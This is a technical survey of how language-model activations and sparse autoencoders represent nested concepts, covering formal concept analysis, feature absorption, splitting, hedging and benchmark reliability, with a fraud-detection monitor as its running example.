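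In the lattice for languages, one concept grouped regions where people speak both German and French, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. No one had defined this concept in advance. Finding such concepts is one attraction of FCA for monitoring, where an unnamed combination of attributes might turn out to be a new kind of scam.

Xiong and Staab argue that models learn concepts mostly from sentences about attributes, because explicit definitions are rare in ordinary text. For example, people often write that eagles fly and hunt, but seldom that an eagle is a raptor. In line with this, the models did better on common diseases than on rare ones, and the biomedical models did better than BERT on diseases. The explanation resembles Nava and Wyart's account of how hierarchy arises from word co-occurrence.

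The table shows which words the model predicts, but not how its activations represent the concepts. The method is also awkward for current chatbots because they predict the next word from the preceding text alone, so the gap has to come at the end of the sentence.

### Attributes as directions with thresholds

To move from predictions to activations, Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives each attribute m a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with vector v has the attribute if

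v·d_m ≥ τ_m

The threshold divides the space with a flat boundary. The points on one side, a region called a half-space, have the attribute. A concept with several attributes is the region where all their half-spaces overlap.

In two dimensions, let the horizontal axis measure deceiving for gain and the vertical axis measure posing as someone else, with both thresholds at 1. A fake invoice at (2, 0) lies in the fraud half-space, a parody post at (0, 3) lies in the impersonation half-space, and a phishing email at (3, 2) lies in both. The phishing region is the corner where the two half-spaces overlap, so phishing can have both fraud and impersonation as parents. Park and colleagues instead gave each concept its own vector and kept only one parent for each.

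Real attributes rarely separate cleanly, so Xiong also defines a soft version of membership, σ(α(v·d_m − τ_m)). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how sharp the boundary is. If the directions are linearly independent, a single shift of all the vectors makes every boundary pass through the origin, so the thresholds can be dropped.

To compare two concepts, Xiong first computes a profile for each. The profile π_C of concept C has one number for each attribute, the average product of C's vectors with that attribute's direction, and is scaled to length one. Concept A is included in concept B to the extent that A is strong on the attributes that are strong in B:

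Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ φ(π_B(m))·σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), with φ(x) = log(1 + e^x)

Both sums run over all the attributes, and φ gives more weight to those that are typical of B.

Suppose that, on the four attributes of the fraud table, phishing has the profile (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), fraud has (1, 0, 0, 0) and payment request has (0, 0, 0, 1). The formula gives 0.572 for the inclusion of phishing in fraud and 0.528 for its inclusion in payment request, so the correct parent scores higher. But it also gives 0.566 for the inclusion of fraud in phishing, which is the wrong way round. The formula separates related concepts from unrelated ones more clearly than it separates parent from child. The range of possible scores also narrows as the number of attributes grows, and with a hundred attributes and profiles of length one it runs only from about 0.47 to 0.53. Whether A counts as a kind of B therefore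 depends heavily on the cut-off, and Xiong does not state which one the experiments used.

### Results on five parts of WordNet

Xiong took the terms for animals, plants, food, events and cognition from WordNet. WordNet records is-a relations but few attributes, so OpenAI's GPT-4o generated a list of attributes for each domain, such as "can fly" and "lays eggs". It then labeled which terms have each attribute. The five resulting tables, one per domain, contain about 2.7 million cells in all.

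Xiong used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and represented each term by its activations at the last layer, averaged over the tokens of its name and then over its synonyms, so "German shepherd" and "Alsatian" contribute to one vector. For each attribute, Xiong used linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the direction that best separates the terms with the attribute from those without it. This direction, with a threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups, is in effect a linear probe for the attribute.

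The table gives F1 scores as percentages. The third column shows how well the directions recover GPT-4o's attributes. The other columns show how well the inclusion score recovers WordNet's is-a relations. The brackets in those columns give the results of a simpler method based on averages.

| Domain | Terms × attributes | Attributes, three models | Is-a, Llama | Is-a, Gemma | Is-a, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
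| Animals | 7,342 × 100 | 82–83 | 77.1 (66.7) | 75.1 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.9) |
| Plants | 7,704 × 145 | 82–83 | 70.4 (63.8) | 71.4 (60.9) | 57.1 (60.5) |
| Food | 2,506 × 184 | 78–80 | 75.4 (55.7) | 75.6 (50.6) | 62.0 (54.8) |
| Events | 1,009 × 60 | 70–72 | 68.3 (59.1) | 65.6 (55.6) | 61.8 (55.0) |
| Cognition | 2,802 × 107 | 74–75 | 69.6 (56.8) | 66.4 (53.4) | 61.1 (52.6) |

Attributes were harder to recover in the two abstract domains. Xiong suggests this is because people can perceive the attributes of physical things, while those of abstract things depend more on the situation. Among Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, larger models did only slightly better in the physical domains but much better in the abstract ones. Fraud probably behaves like the abstract domains, so results from small models may understate what larger ones represent. The gap between physical and abstract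 domains is less regular for is-a relations. Mistral did about as well on events as on food, and worse on plants.

On plants, Mistral's F1 of 57.1 is also below the simpler method's 60.5, although its precision and recall were both higher (65.7 and 60.6, against 61.2 and 60.0). Averaging the scores for yes and no answers can produce an F1 below both precision and recall when the method gives one answer far too often. The low F1 may therefore be due to the cut-off rather than the directions.

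Xiong also tested meets and joins on 200 pairs of terms in each domain. In every domain, the method ranked the correct WordNet terms higher than the simpler method did. The individual examples are more mixed. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave "predator", "animal" and "canine", which cover both, but also "pet". The meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "pony", "stallion" and "foal", although in FCA it should contain only animals that are both horse and zebra.

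The formula may cause this. Xiong defines the meet as the region that satisfies the attributes of both concepts, but computes its profile by taking the smaller of the two values for each attribute. If fraud has the profile (1, 0) and impersonation has (0, 1), their meet is (0, 0), in which neither attribute is strong. Taking the larger values would give (1, 1), which describes phishing, but Xiong uses them for the join.

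### Whether the lattice belongs to the model

Xiong proves that for any set of object vectors and attribute directions with thresholds, the resulting concepts form a complete lattice, in which every collection of concepts has a meet and a join. The proof uses the directions and thresholds only to fill in a yes/no table, and the rest, as Xiong notes, is a standard result of FCA. Ganter and colleagues present it as the basic theorem of the field, that every formal context yields a complete lattice and every complete lattice comes from some formal context. Random vectors and random directions would therefore also yield a complete lattice. Raising the confidence required for a yes changes the table and therefore the lattice, so the same activations can produce many different lattices.

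Evidence that models represent this structure therefore has to come from the F1 scores, starting with those for attributes. Xiong fits the directions with labelled examples in a space of several thousand dimensions, where a linear classifier can fit even arbitrary labels if there are few enough examples. Xiong mentions a training set but does not describe how the terms were divided. The scores are somewhat reassuring, because events have the fewest terms and would be the easiest to fit by accident, yet their attributes have the lowest scores. A better check would be to shuffle the labels of each attribute, fit new directions, and test them on unseen terms. Golechha and colleagues showed why such controls matter when they found that made-up categories passed the tests for right angles and polytopes.

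The labels are another weakness because they come from GPT-4o's answers about animals and plants. A high score shows that one language model's activations match another's answers, and both models may make the same mistakes. GPT-4o may also have assigned some attributes to whole groups, for example by marking every bird as able to fly. The direction for "can fly" could then mostly represent whether something is a bird.

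The is-a scores are better evidence, since people wrote WordNet. How much they show depends on which false pairs were in the test, and Xiong does not describe those pairs. If they were unrelated terms, such as "beagle" and "trout", a similarity measure would be enough to reject them. Reversed pairs, such as "dog is a kind of beagle", would test whether the method can identify the more general term, and the fraud example suggests that the formula has difficulty with this.

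Half of the test pairs were probably true. On food, the random method had a precision of 25, a recall of 50 and an F1 of 33.3 with two of the models. Giving every pair the same answer in an evenly divided test produces exactly these scores when they are averaged over the true and false classes. True pairs are much rarer when building a hierarchy from scratch. The 7,342 animal terms form about 54 million ordered pairs, and WordNet has only 7,473 direct links among them. A method that accepted one false pair in ten would add more than 5 million false links.

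WordNet is also a poor place to test the main advantage of a lattice over a tree. A tree with 7,342 terms has 7,341 links, and the animal data has only 132 more. By the same count, at most about 2–7% of the terms in each domain have a second parent. The test of meets used pairs of terms that share a descendant, but in a near-tree most such pairs have one term above the other, so their meet is just the lower term. A set of harmful behaviours with many overlapping categories would be more informative.

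With firm thresholds, any message in the phishing region is also in the fraud half-space, because deceiving for gain is one of the conditions for phishing. A monitor could use this property, which sparse autoencoders don't guarantee, since their parent feature can be inactive while the child is active. Detection is less reliable for the narrower concept, because a mistake on any attribute is enough to miss it. If three detectors each catch 80% of cases and miss them independently, all three fire on only 51% of phishing emails. To detect fraud, the monitor uses a single direction fitted with labels, which is the ordinary linear probe for fraud. The lattice can help describe what kind of fraud the probe has found, but it does not help the probe find more.

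## How sparse autoencoders split and absorb nested concepts

The training loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) measures only reconstruction error and sparsity. When concepts are nested, an SAE can often lower that loss by keeping the parent latent inactive whenever a child latent is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024; NeurIPS 2025) and found it in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

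### Why training favours absorption

Let p be a unit vector for fraud, and let c be a unit vector, orthogonal to p, for what distinguishes phishing from other fraud. Suppose 40% of frauds are phishing. Ignoring everything else in the text, the activation is p + c for those frauds and p for the other 60%.

An SAE with two latents could give the fraud latent the direction p and the phishing latent the direction c. The fraud latent is then active on every fraud and the phishing latent on 40% of them, an average of 1.4 active latents per fraud. But the SAE could also give the phishing latent the direction p + c. That latent reconstructs a phishing email on its own, and the fraud latent has to stay at zero, since it would add p a second time. The average drops to 1.0 and the reconstruction is still perfect, but the fraud latent is active only on the 60% of frauds that aren't phishing.

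Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can move gradually from the first arrangement to the second, with the loss falling all the way. They let a number δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | p − δc | p |
| Child latent | c | c + δp |

On a phishing email, the parent latent has the value (p − δc)·(p + c) = 1 − δ, and the child latent has the value 1. The rebuilt activation is (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c for every δ, so the reconstruction error stays at zero. The sum of the latent values, which the sparsity penalty pushes down, averages

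P(parent and child)·(2 − δ) + P(parent alone)

In the fraud example this is 0.4(2 − δ) + 0.6 = 1.4 − 0.4δ, which falls steadily from 1.4 to 1.0 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Gradient-based training can follow this slope, but the average number of active latents has no slope to follow because it stays at 1.4 until δ reaches 1.

The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer as δ increases. Many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length one, so the child latent must take the value √(1 + δ²) to compensate. The average becomes 0.4(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + 0.6, which still falls as δ increases, but only to about 1.17. A Top-K SAE has no penalty to reduce, but absorption still helps it because a phishing email then takes up one of the K places instead of two.

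To test whether training produces absorption, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature (the child), present in 5% of samples, appear only alongside another (the parent), present in 25%. The SAE learned the absorbed arrangement, so the parent latent did not activate on the fifth of the parent's samples that also contained the child. When the child occasionally appeared without the parent, the parent latent's activation on samples containing both fell only from 1.00 to 0.67. They call this milder form partial absorption.

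Absorption is hard to notice from the parent latent alone, because its decoder direction is still exactly p and the texts that activate it most are all frauds. To detect it, someone has to run the latent on a labelled set of frauds and count the ones that fail to activate it.

### Splitting and dictionary size

A small SAE might have a single latent for punctuation marks, active on commas, full stops and question marks. The SAE then reconstructs all three as the same vector and loses the differences between them. A larger SAE can have one latent per mark, each with a direction that includes what punctuation marks have in common. Still only one latent is active on each mark, but the reconstruction is better, and the general punctuation latent is no longer needed. Feature splitting is in this sense the extreme case of absorption, where the child latents together cover every case of the parent.

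A larger dictionary (one with more latents) causes more splitting because the extra latents reduce reconstruction error without making the code less sparse. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) recount an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three latents in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs. In one SAE, they found a latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a small l.

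They do not consider such a split harmful in itself, since anyone looking for "starts with L" would find both latents. Finding every latent for fraud would be harder, because the concept could split into dozens of latents and there is no complete list of types of fraud to check them against.

The opposite outcome, in which the parent latent survives and the children disappear, is also possible. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it is cheaper. They suppose that k children of one parent are present at once and that each contributes v + αrᵢ, where v is the parent direction, rᵢ is the child's own direction and α is the size of the child's own part. The loss adds λ for every active latent. Using k child latents costs λk and leaves no error, while a single parent latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The parent latent alone is at least as cheap when

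λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and about 0.31 with five. With one child present there is no threshold, because each option uses one latent and the child latent leaves no error. A punctuation mark can't be both a comma and a full stop, so punctuation should split as soon as the SAE has enough latents.

A hierarchy with one latent for the parent and one for each child's own part would need k + 1 active latents to reach zero error. Child latents that each carry the parent direction need only k, so the hierarchy is never optimal under this loss.

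Zhang, Yuan and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that the children disappear, which is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by it. Top-K SAEs that they trained on artificial data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. Their evidence from SAEs for a real language model, the small Pythia-160m, is weaker. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41, which they traced to differences in the size of the word families. They then developed another measure on 50 WordNet families and, without changing it further, obtained correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on new families. This second test is a fair confirmation of the new measure, but it concerns the directions of latents and does not show how often a parent latent fails to activate.

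### Decomposing latents with meta-SAEs

Larger SAEs might keep splitting concepts until they reach basic units that can't be split further. Leask and colleagues tested this idea with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement meant the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and a worse reconstruction meant the smaller SAE already had it.

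Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs therefore miss some concepts altogether. Some of the other latents each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggested that the larger SAE had combined those latents.

A sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine concepts. For example, if shapes are red, green or blue and are circles, squares or triangles, six latents can describe them, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so an SAE with enough latents will tend to learn a "blue square" latent, even though colour and shape are independent and neither is a parent of the other.

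To break down such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

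The latent for one name starting with E includes the direction for a capital E, as expected from absorption. The latent for rugby likewise includes the direction for "words starting with R".

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a complete set of indivisible units, and they advise trying several sizes for each task. The parts that the meta-SAE finds may not be basic units either, because it explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and, as an SAE itself, has the same tendency to combine concepts. Someone building a fraud monitor has no reason to expect any particular dictionary size to provide a latent exactly as general as the concept of fraud.

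### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A small dictionary avoids much of the splitting and absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes related features into the latents it has. This mixing has a different cause, the reconstruction error.

The fraud example shows why. An SAE with a single latent in direction p rebuilds ordinary frauds perfectly but leaves an error of 1 on every phishing email, or 0.4 on average. Tilting the direction towards c slightly raises the error on ordinary frauds but greatly lowers it on phishing emails. The best unit direction is proportional to 2p + c, which halves the average error.

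| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Active latents per fraud | Average squared error | Frauds that activate the fraud latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents, separate | p and c | 1.4 | 0 | 100% |
| Two latents, absorbed | p and p + c | 1.0 | 0 | 60% |
| One latent, fraud only | p | 1.0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| One latent, hedged | 2p + c | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100% |

Hedging does little apparent harm in the table, where the hedged latent still responds to every fraud, but it does more damage when features are merely correlated. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that a single latent tracking one feature also took in part of a second feature that often, but not always, occurred with the first. A strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this in their experiment. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent took in a negative amount of the second one, and a stronger penalty did not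 help. If fraud and banking often occur together, a fraud latent could likewise pick up some of the direction for banking and respond to honest letters from a bank.

They measured hedging in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and training it further. If an old latent had been representing a feature that had no latent of its own, its decoder direction should change once a new latent represents that feature. In one case, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent whose direction changed most was one for "rel", the HTML attribute that links a page to its style sheets and other files. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536.

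Narrowing an SAE therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, and widening it has the opposite effects. Some newer designs train narrow and wide dictionaries together and have to balance the two problems. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso suspect that both problems contribute to SAEs' poor performance compared with ordinary linear probes.

### The first-letter experiment

To find absorption in a real model, researchers need a parent concept whose cases nobody disputes. Chanin and colleagues chose spelling, with "starts with S" as the parent and a word such as "short" as a child, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S.

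They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. The probes serve as ground truth: if the probe for S detects the letter but the "starts with S" latent is inactive, the latent has failed to capture information that the activation contains.

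They compared the probes with Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. None of the SAEs matched the probes on average. Latents in the sparser SAEs were usually right when active but missed many words, while those in the less sparse SAEs caught more words but had more false positives.

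One latent at layer 3 looked like a good detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it was about five times as active as the first latent usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had almost no effect if the researchers had already removed the S direction from it. The model was therefore using the S component that the "short" latent had absorbed, not something else about the word.

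To count such cases automatically, they first identify the main latents for each letter, adding a second or third if it raises the F1 of a small probe by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as between capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption. Next they collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but that none of the main latents activate on. For each of these words, they estimate how much switching off each latent would harm the model's spelling. They record an absorption if the most harmful latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

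The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs and showed no clear pattern across layers. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the researchers trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including Top-K SAEs. The rule probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is weakly active.

A latent can miss examples of its concept even when no other latent has absorbed them. In their geometric study of SAEs, Zhang and colleagues repeated the absorption test on their own SAEs and again found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. But in their standard ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents were active on only 9–70% of a letter's words, and no other latent had absorbed the missing ones. Adding the child latents to a monitor would not recover the missing words in such an SAE.

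Absorption may also be unusually likely in spelling tasks. "Short" is a single token that always starts with S, whereas phishing takes many forms and a model may not always represent it as fraud. The artificial data suggests that when the narrower concept does not always occur with the broader one, absorption weakens the parent latent more often than it turns it off.

### The SAEBench score and its reliability

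The original rule stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so switching off latents at the word itself changes little. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight measures of SAE quality, adapts the test to all layers and extends it to partial absorption and to cases with several absorbing latents.

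Their version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same scoring to other families of concepts. It says full absorption requires the main latents to be inactive and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe. For example, if the main latents are inactive on "short", the projection is 10, and the latent for "short" supplies 5, the word counts as fully absorbed. A second score covers words on which the main latents are active but supply less than the full projection, and it attributes the rest to up to three other latents. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the same 40% threshold and keeps the original rule's cosine limit of 0.025. The change increases coverage but gives up causal evidence, since a latent can contribute to the S direction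 at a layer where the model no longer uses it.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption increased with the number of latents in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. It fell as L0 rose. One design reconstructed activations better than another but showed more absorption, so good reconstruction does not imply low absorption. Pythia-160m showed a different pattern of results from Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because such a small model represents spelling poorly.

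Later work has cast doubt on parts of the suite. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its measures by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them through training, and, where possible, comparing them with the truth on artificial data. Two measures failed. One switches off the latents linked to a class, such as a profession, and checks that only the probe for that class loses accuracy. The other removes latents linked to a misleading cue used by a biased classifier. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

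The remaining measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each from three random starting points. Only 7 of 34 scores differed among the four SAEs by more than chance variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable measure outside reconstruction was a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five.

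The audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one fault and does not measure general quality. The score's noise level and its agreement with the ground truth on synthetic data are therefore unknown. Noise probably doesn't explain the gap between Matryoshka SAEs and the rest, because the gap is wide. Small differences between similar SAEs are less reliable unless they recur across several training runs. Whatever the size of the difference, the standard score is based on only 26 letters.

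### When trained SAEs recover the true features

The discussion so far has assumed that latents roughly match the model's features, except for particular kinds of errors. Researchers can check this assumption on artificial data, where the features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) set out to map when an SAE recovers nested features and when it merges them.

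The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, so the features overlapped, and up to eight were present at once on average. Plascencia grouped them into 128 pairs and varied the sparsity penalty, the dictionary size, and the share of pairs in which the child could appear only with its parent. The features counted as recovered if each had its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it pointed along a combination of two features, as the absorbed direction p + c does.

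None of the first 200 training runs, which covered 10 of the 165 planned combinations of settings, produced a full recovery or a merge. A faster training method then allowed another 3,300 runs covering all 165 combinations, and these produced none either. A third of those 3,300 runs used only 128 latents, so they could not have recovered all 256 features, but the rest could have.

Instead, the SAEs settled into what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but the latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. In the first 200 runs, 44 SAEs matched at least one feature, but the matches made up just 0.4% of the total possible. Training twice as long at the most promising setting made no difference. Using a dictionary of 512 latents helped more than any other change, but still matched under 5% of features.

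Nesting made little difference. In the faster runs, the best settings matched 4.6% of features when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were. The comparison is confounded because a nested child is also much rarer than an ordinary feature. Still, hierarchy was evidently not the main obstacle in this data.

The results seem to contradict the four-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues, in which an SAE recovered independent features perfectly and absorbed nested ones, but the features in that experiment were at right angles and few were present at once. The type of SAE also matters. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used 16 overlapping features in 8 dimensions, with three present at a time and no hierarchy, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. The average cosine between true features and their matched latents was 0.97 for a Top-K SAE with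 the right K, but only 0.63 for a standard SAE. Plascencia tested only standard SAEs, so a Top-K SAE might do better on the harder data.

The derivation of absorption shows which arrangement has the lower loss, but Plascencia's runs show that training may not reach it. SAEs for language models are probably not in the same diffuse state. In Plascencia's runs, 23–48% of the latents were active on a typical input, whereas a language-model SAE usually activates 20 to 200 out of many thousands. The "starts with S" latent also has an F1 of 0.81, so it tracks its concept far better than a diffuse latent would. Fraud and phishing have no agreed list of cases, so checking whether a latent tracks them would require a labelled test set. Low reconstruction error is not enough, because an SAE can achieve it while recovering almost none of the concepts.

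## The lattice found inside trained sparse autoencoders

A trained SAE provides the kind of table used in formal concept analysis (FCA). The objects are tokens, the attributes are latents, and a token has an attribute when the latent is active on it. In the revised version of their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues built these tables for 36 SAEs and looked for human concepts in them. They found little of the human hierarchy. The latents formed their own hierarchy, a small part of which corresponds to is-a relations.

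The 36 SAEs come from the SAEBench suite and reconstruct the activations of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. Half are ReLU SAEs and half are Top-K. Each type comes in three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. The objects are the 168,964 tokens in the model's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each token is placed in a first-letter prompt like those of Chanin and colleagues. A linear probe on the same activations identifies the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the activations usually encode the letter even when an SAE has no good latent for it.

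### Placing a human concept among the latents

Here, a concept such as "starts with s" is the set of tokens it applies to. Exact FCA would describe it by the latents active on every one of those tokens, but a latent nearly always misses a few. Under the exact rule, the larger concept had no usable latent in 96% of the nested pairs Zhang and colleagues examined.

They therefore count a latent as covering a concept if it is active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. Intersecting all the latents that cover a concept, as FCA would, still loses many of its tokens. Suppose a concept has five tokens, and one latent is active on all five, another on the first four, and a third on the last four. Each latent covers the concept, but all three are active together on only the middle three tokens, or 60%. In the real SAEs, the intersection contained less than 70% of the letter's tokens for 84% of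 letters in Top-K SAEs and 99% in ReLU SAEs.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by mapping each concept to its smallest cover, which they call its node. Suppose 1,000 texts are about fraud. One latent is active on 900 of them and on 4,000 texts overall, a second on 750 of them and 1,200 overall, and a third on 500 of them and no other texts. The third is active on too few fraud texts to be a cover, and the second is smaller than the first, so the second is the node. A concept has no node if no latent covers it, or if its smallest cover is active on more than half of all tokens.

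By the same threshold, one latent lies below another if at least 70% of its tokens also activate the other. This allows for noisy data, but the result is not strictly a lattice, or even an ordering, because the relation is not transitive. If seven of a latent's ten tokens activate a second latent, and 70 of the second latent's 100 tokens activate a third, the first and third may share no tokens. Someone who followed the links up from phishing to fraud and then to crime would therefore have to check phishing against crime separately. Zhang and colleagues set the 70% by hand and only partly tested other values, so the exact percentages below depend on that choice.

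### How much of the human hierarchy survives

The 36 SAEs and 26 letters give 936 nodes to look for, and only 5% of them matched their letter. In the most common case (55%), the node was active on a median of 97% of the tokens that start with its letter, but its total number of active tokens was 2.7 times the number that start with that letter. Roughly two-thirds of the tokens that activate such a node therefore start with something else. The node for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox".

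The extra tokens tend to have the letter near the start. A letter's node was active on 25–90% of the tokens where that letter was only in second place, compared with 3–27% of the tokens where it was in neither of the first two places. The SAE seems to have learned something like "b near the beginning", which is close to the human concept but not the same. Picking the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest cover also gave a match of 5%.

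To test nesting, Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,628 concepts, including letters, prefixes, and lists of weekdays, animals and countries. These form 1,614 pairs in which one concept contains the other, or 58,104 cases across the 36 SAEs. The table shows the outcomes in percent. In the two control rows, a random subset of the parent, equal in size to the real child, replaces the child. In a few tenths of a percent of cases, the parent's node was below the child's.

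| Child and parent | Cases | Nodes stay nested | Same node | Not nested | Parent has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 58,104 | 0.8 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 30.1 |
| Two-letter prefix in its letter | 11,484 | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Control: random part of the letter | 11,484 | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list in its group | 396 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Control: random part of the group | 396 | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

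Parent and child get the same node when the child has no smaller latent of its own. This happens even more often with random subsets, so it shows only that the SAE does not single out the child. Random subsets seldom produce pairs that are not nested, which makes those pairs more interesting. Tokens that start with "tw" usually activate the nodes of both t and w. In one SAE, the node of w is about half the size of the node of t, so it becomes the node of "tw", although only 6% of the tokens that activate it also activate the node of t. The human hierarchy puts "tw" under t alone, while in the SAE it has two parents.

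Hierarchies based on meaning have this problem too. Weekdays have their own latents, but these tend to lie outside the node for "time". Across all the word lists, 60% of the pairs were not nested, but 12% stayed nested, a much higher share than for any kind of spelling pair.

The 0.8% figure is weak evidence about concepts like fraud, because 68% of the cases place a three-letter prefix under a two-letter one, such as "str" under "st". An SAE gains little from giving these separate latents. The word lists are the most similar to a hierarchy that places phishing under fraud, but their 396 cases come from only 11 pairs of concepts. All the concepts are properties of single tokens, whereas fraud usually takes at least a sentence to recognise.

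The links between latents failed more often than the parent's coverage of the child. When the parent had a node, that node still covered the child in 78–98% of cases, depending on the kind of pair. A monitor that read the "time" node would usually detect a weekday, but one that searched upwards from the weekday latent would usually not find "time".

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues tested another model, Pythia-160m, by adding the direction of a WordNet family, such as fruit, to its activations. The model became more likely to predict the name of the family's parent concept, but adding a child's direction had the same median effect. The experiment therefore showed that the SAE had found a direction for the family, but it did not distinguish the parent from its children.

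### A hierarchy among the latents themselves

A hierarchy can also be built from the latents, without matching them to human concepts. For each latent, Zhang and colleagues looked for its upper latent, the smallest one that it lies below. They then used rules written by a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to test whether the two were a true hypernym pair. For each latent, they gave the model 30 tokens that activate it and 30 that don't, and the model wrote a rule of at most 20 words. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and a new sample of tokens, and it selected the tokens that fit the rule. A pair passed if the upper latent's rule fit the lower latent's tokens and the lower latent's rule did not fit the rest of the upper latent's tokens.

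Pairs passed more often when the upper latent was more specific. When it was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of pairs passed, including those that placed latents for Reuters and CNN below one for news media. The rate fell to 32% for upper latents active on 1–10% of tokens, and to 3% for those active on more than 10%. No pair passed when the researchers replaced the upper latent with an unrelated one of the same size.

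Most links are poor because 87% of children lie under a wide latent. If the tested pairs are typical, only about 7–12% of all links are hypernym relations. Discarding the wide latents would leave a much cleaner hierarchy, but it would cover few of the latents.

The 70% figure comes from only 40 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The rules for the upper latents were also narrower than the latents. On average, they matched 81% of the child's tokens but only 35% of the upper latent's other tokens. The child's rule matched 22% of those other tokens, so many of the upper rules may describe something only slightly broader than the child.

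The rules are generally weak. Claude Haiku wrote one for 79% of randomly chosen latents, but only 26% of the latents had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. A rule for the node of b scored 0.93 on a balanced sample but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where far more tokens wrongly fit the rule. A monitor for a rare kind of harm would have the same problem. Chanin audited SAE benchmarks and found that scores for labels written by a language model hardly change across repeated tests. He could not check whether the scores are accurate, because his artificial data contains no text for a label to describe.

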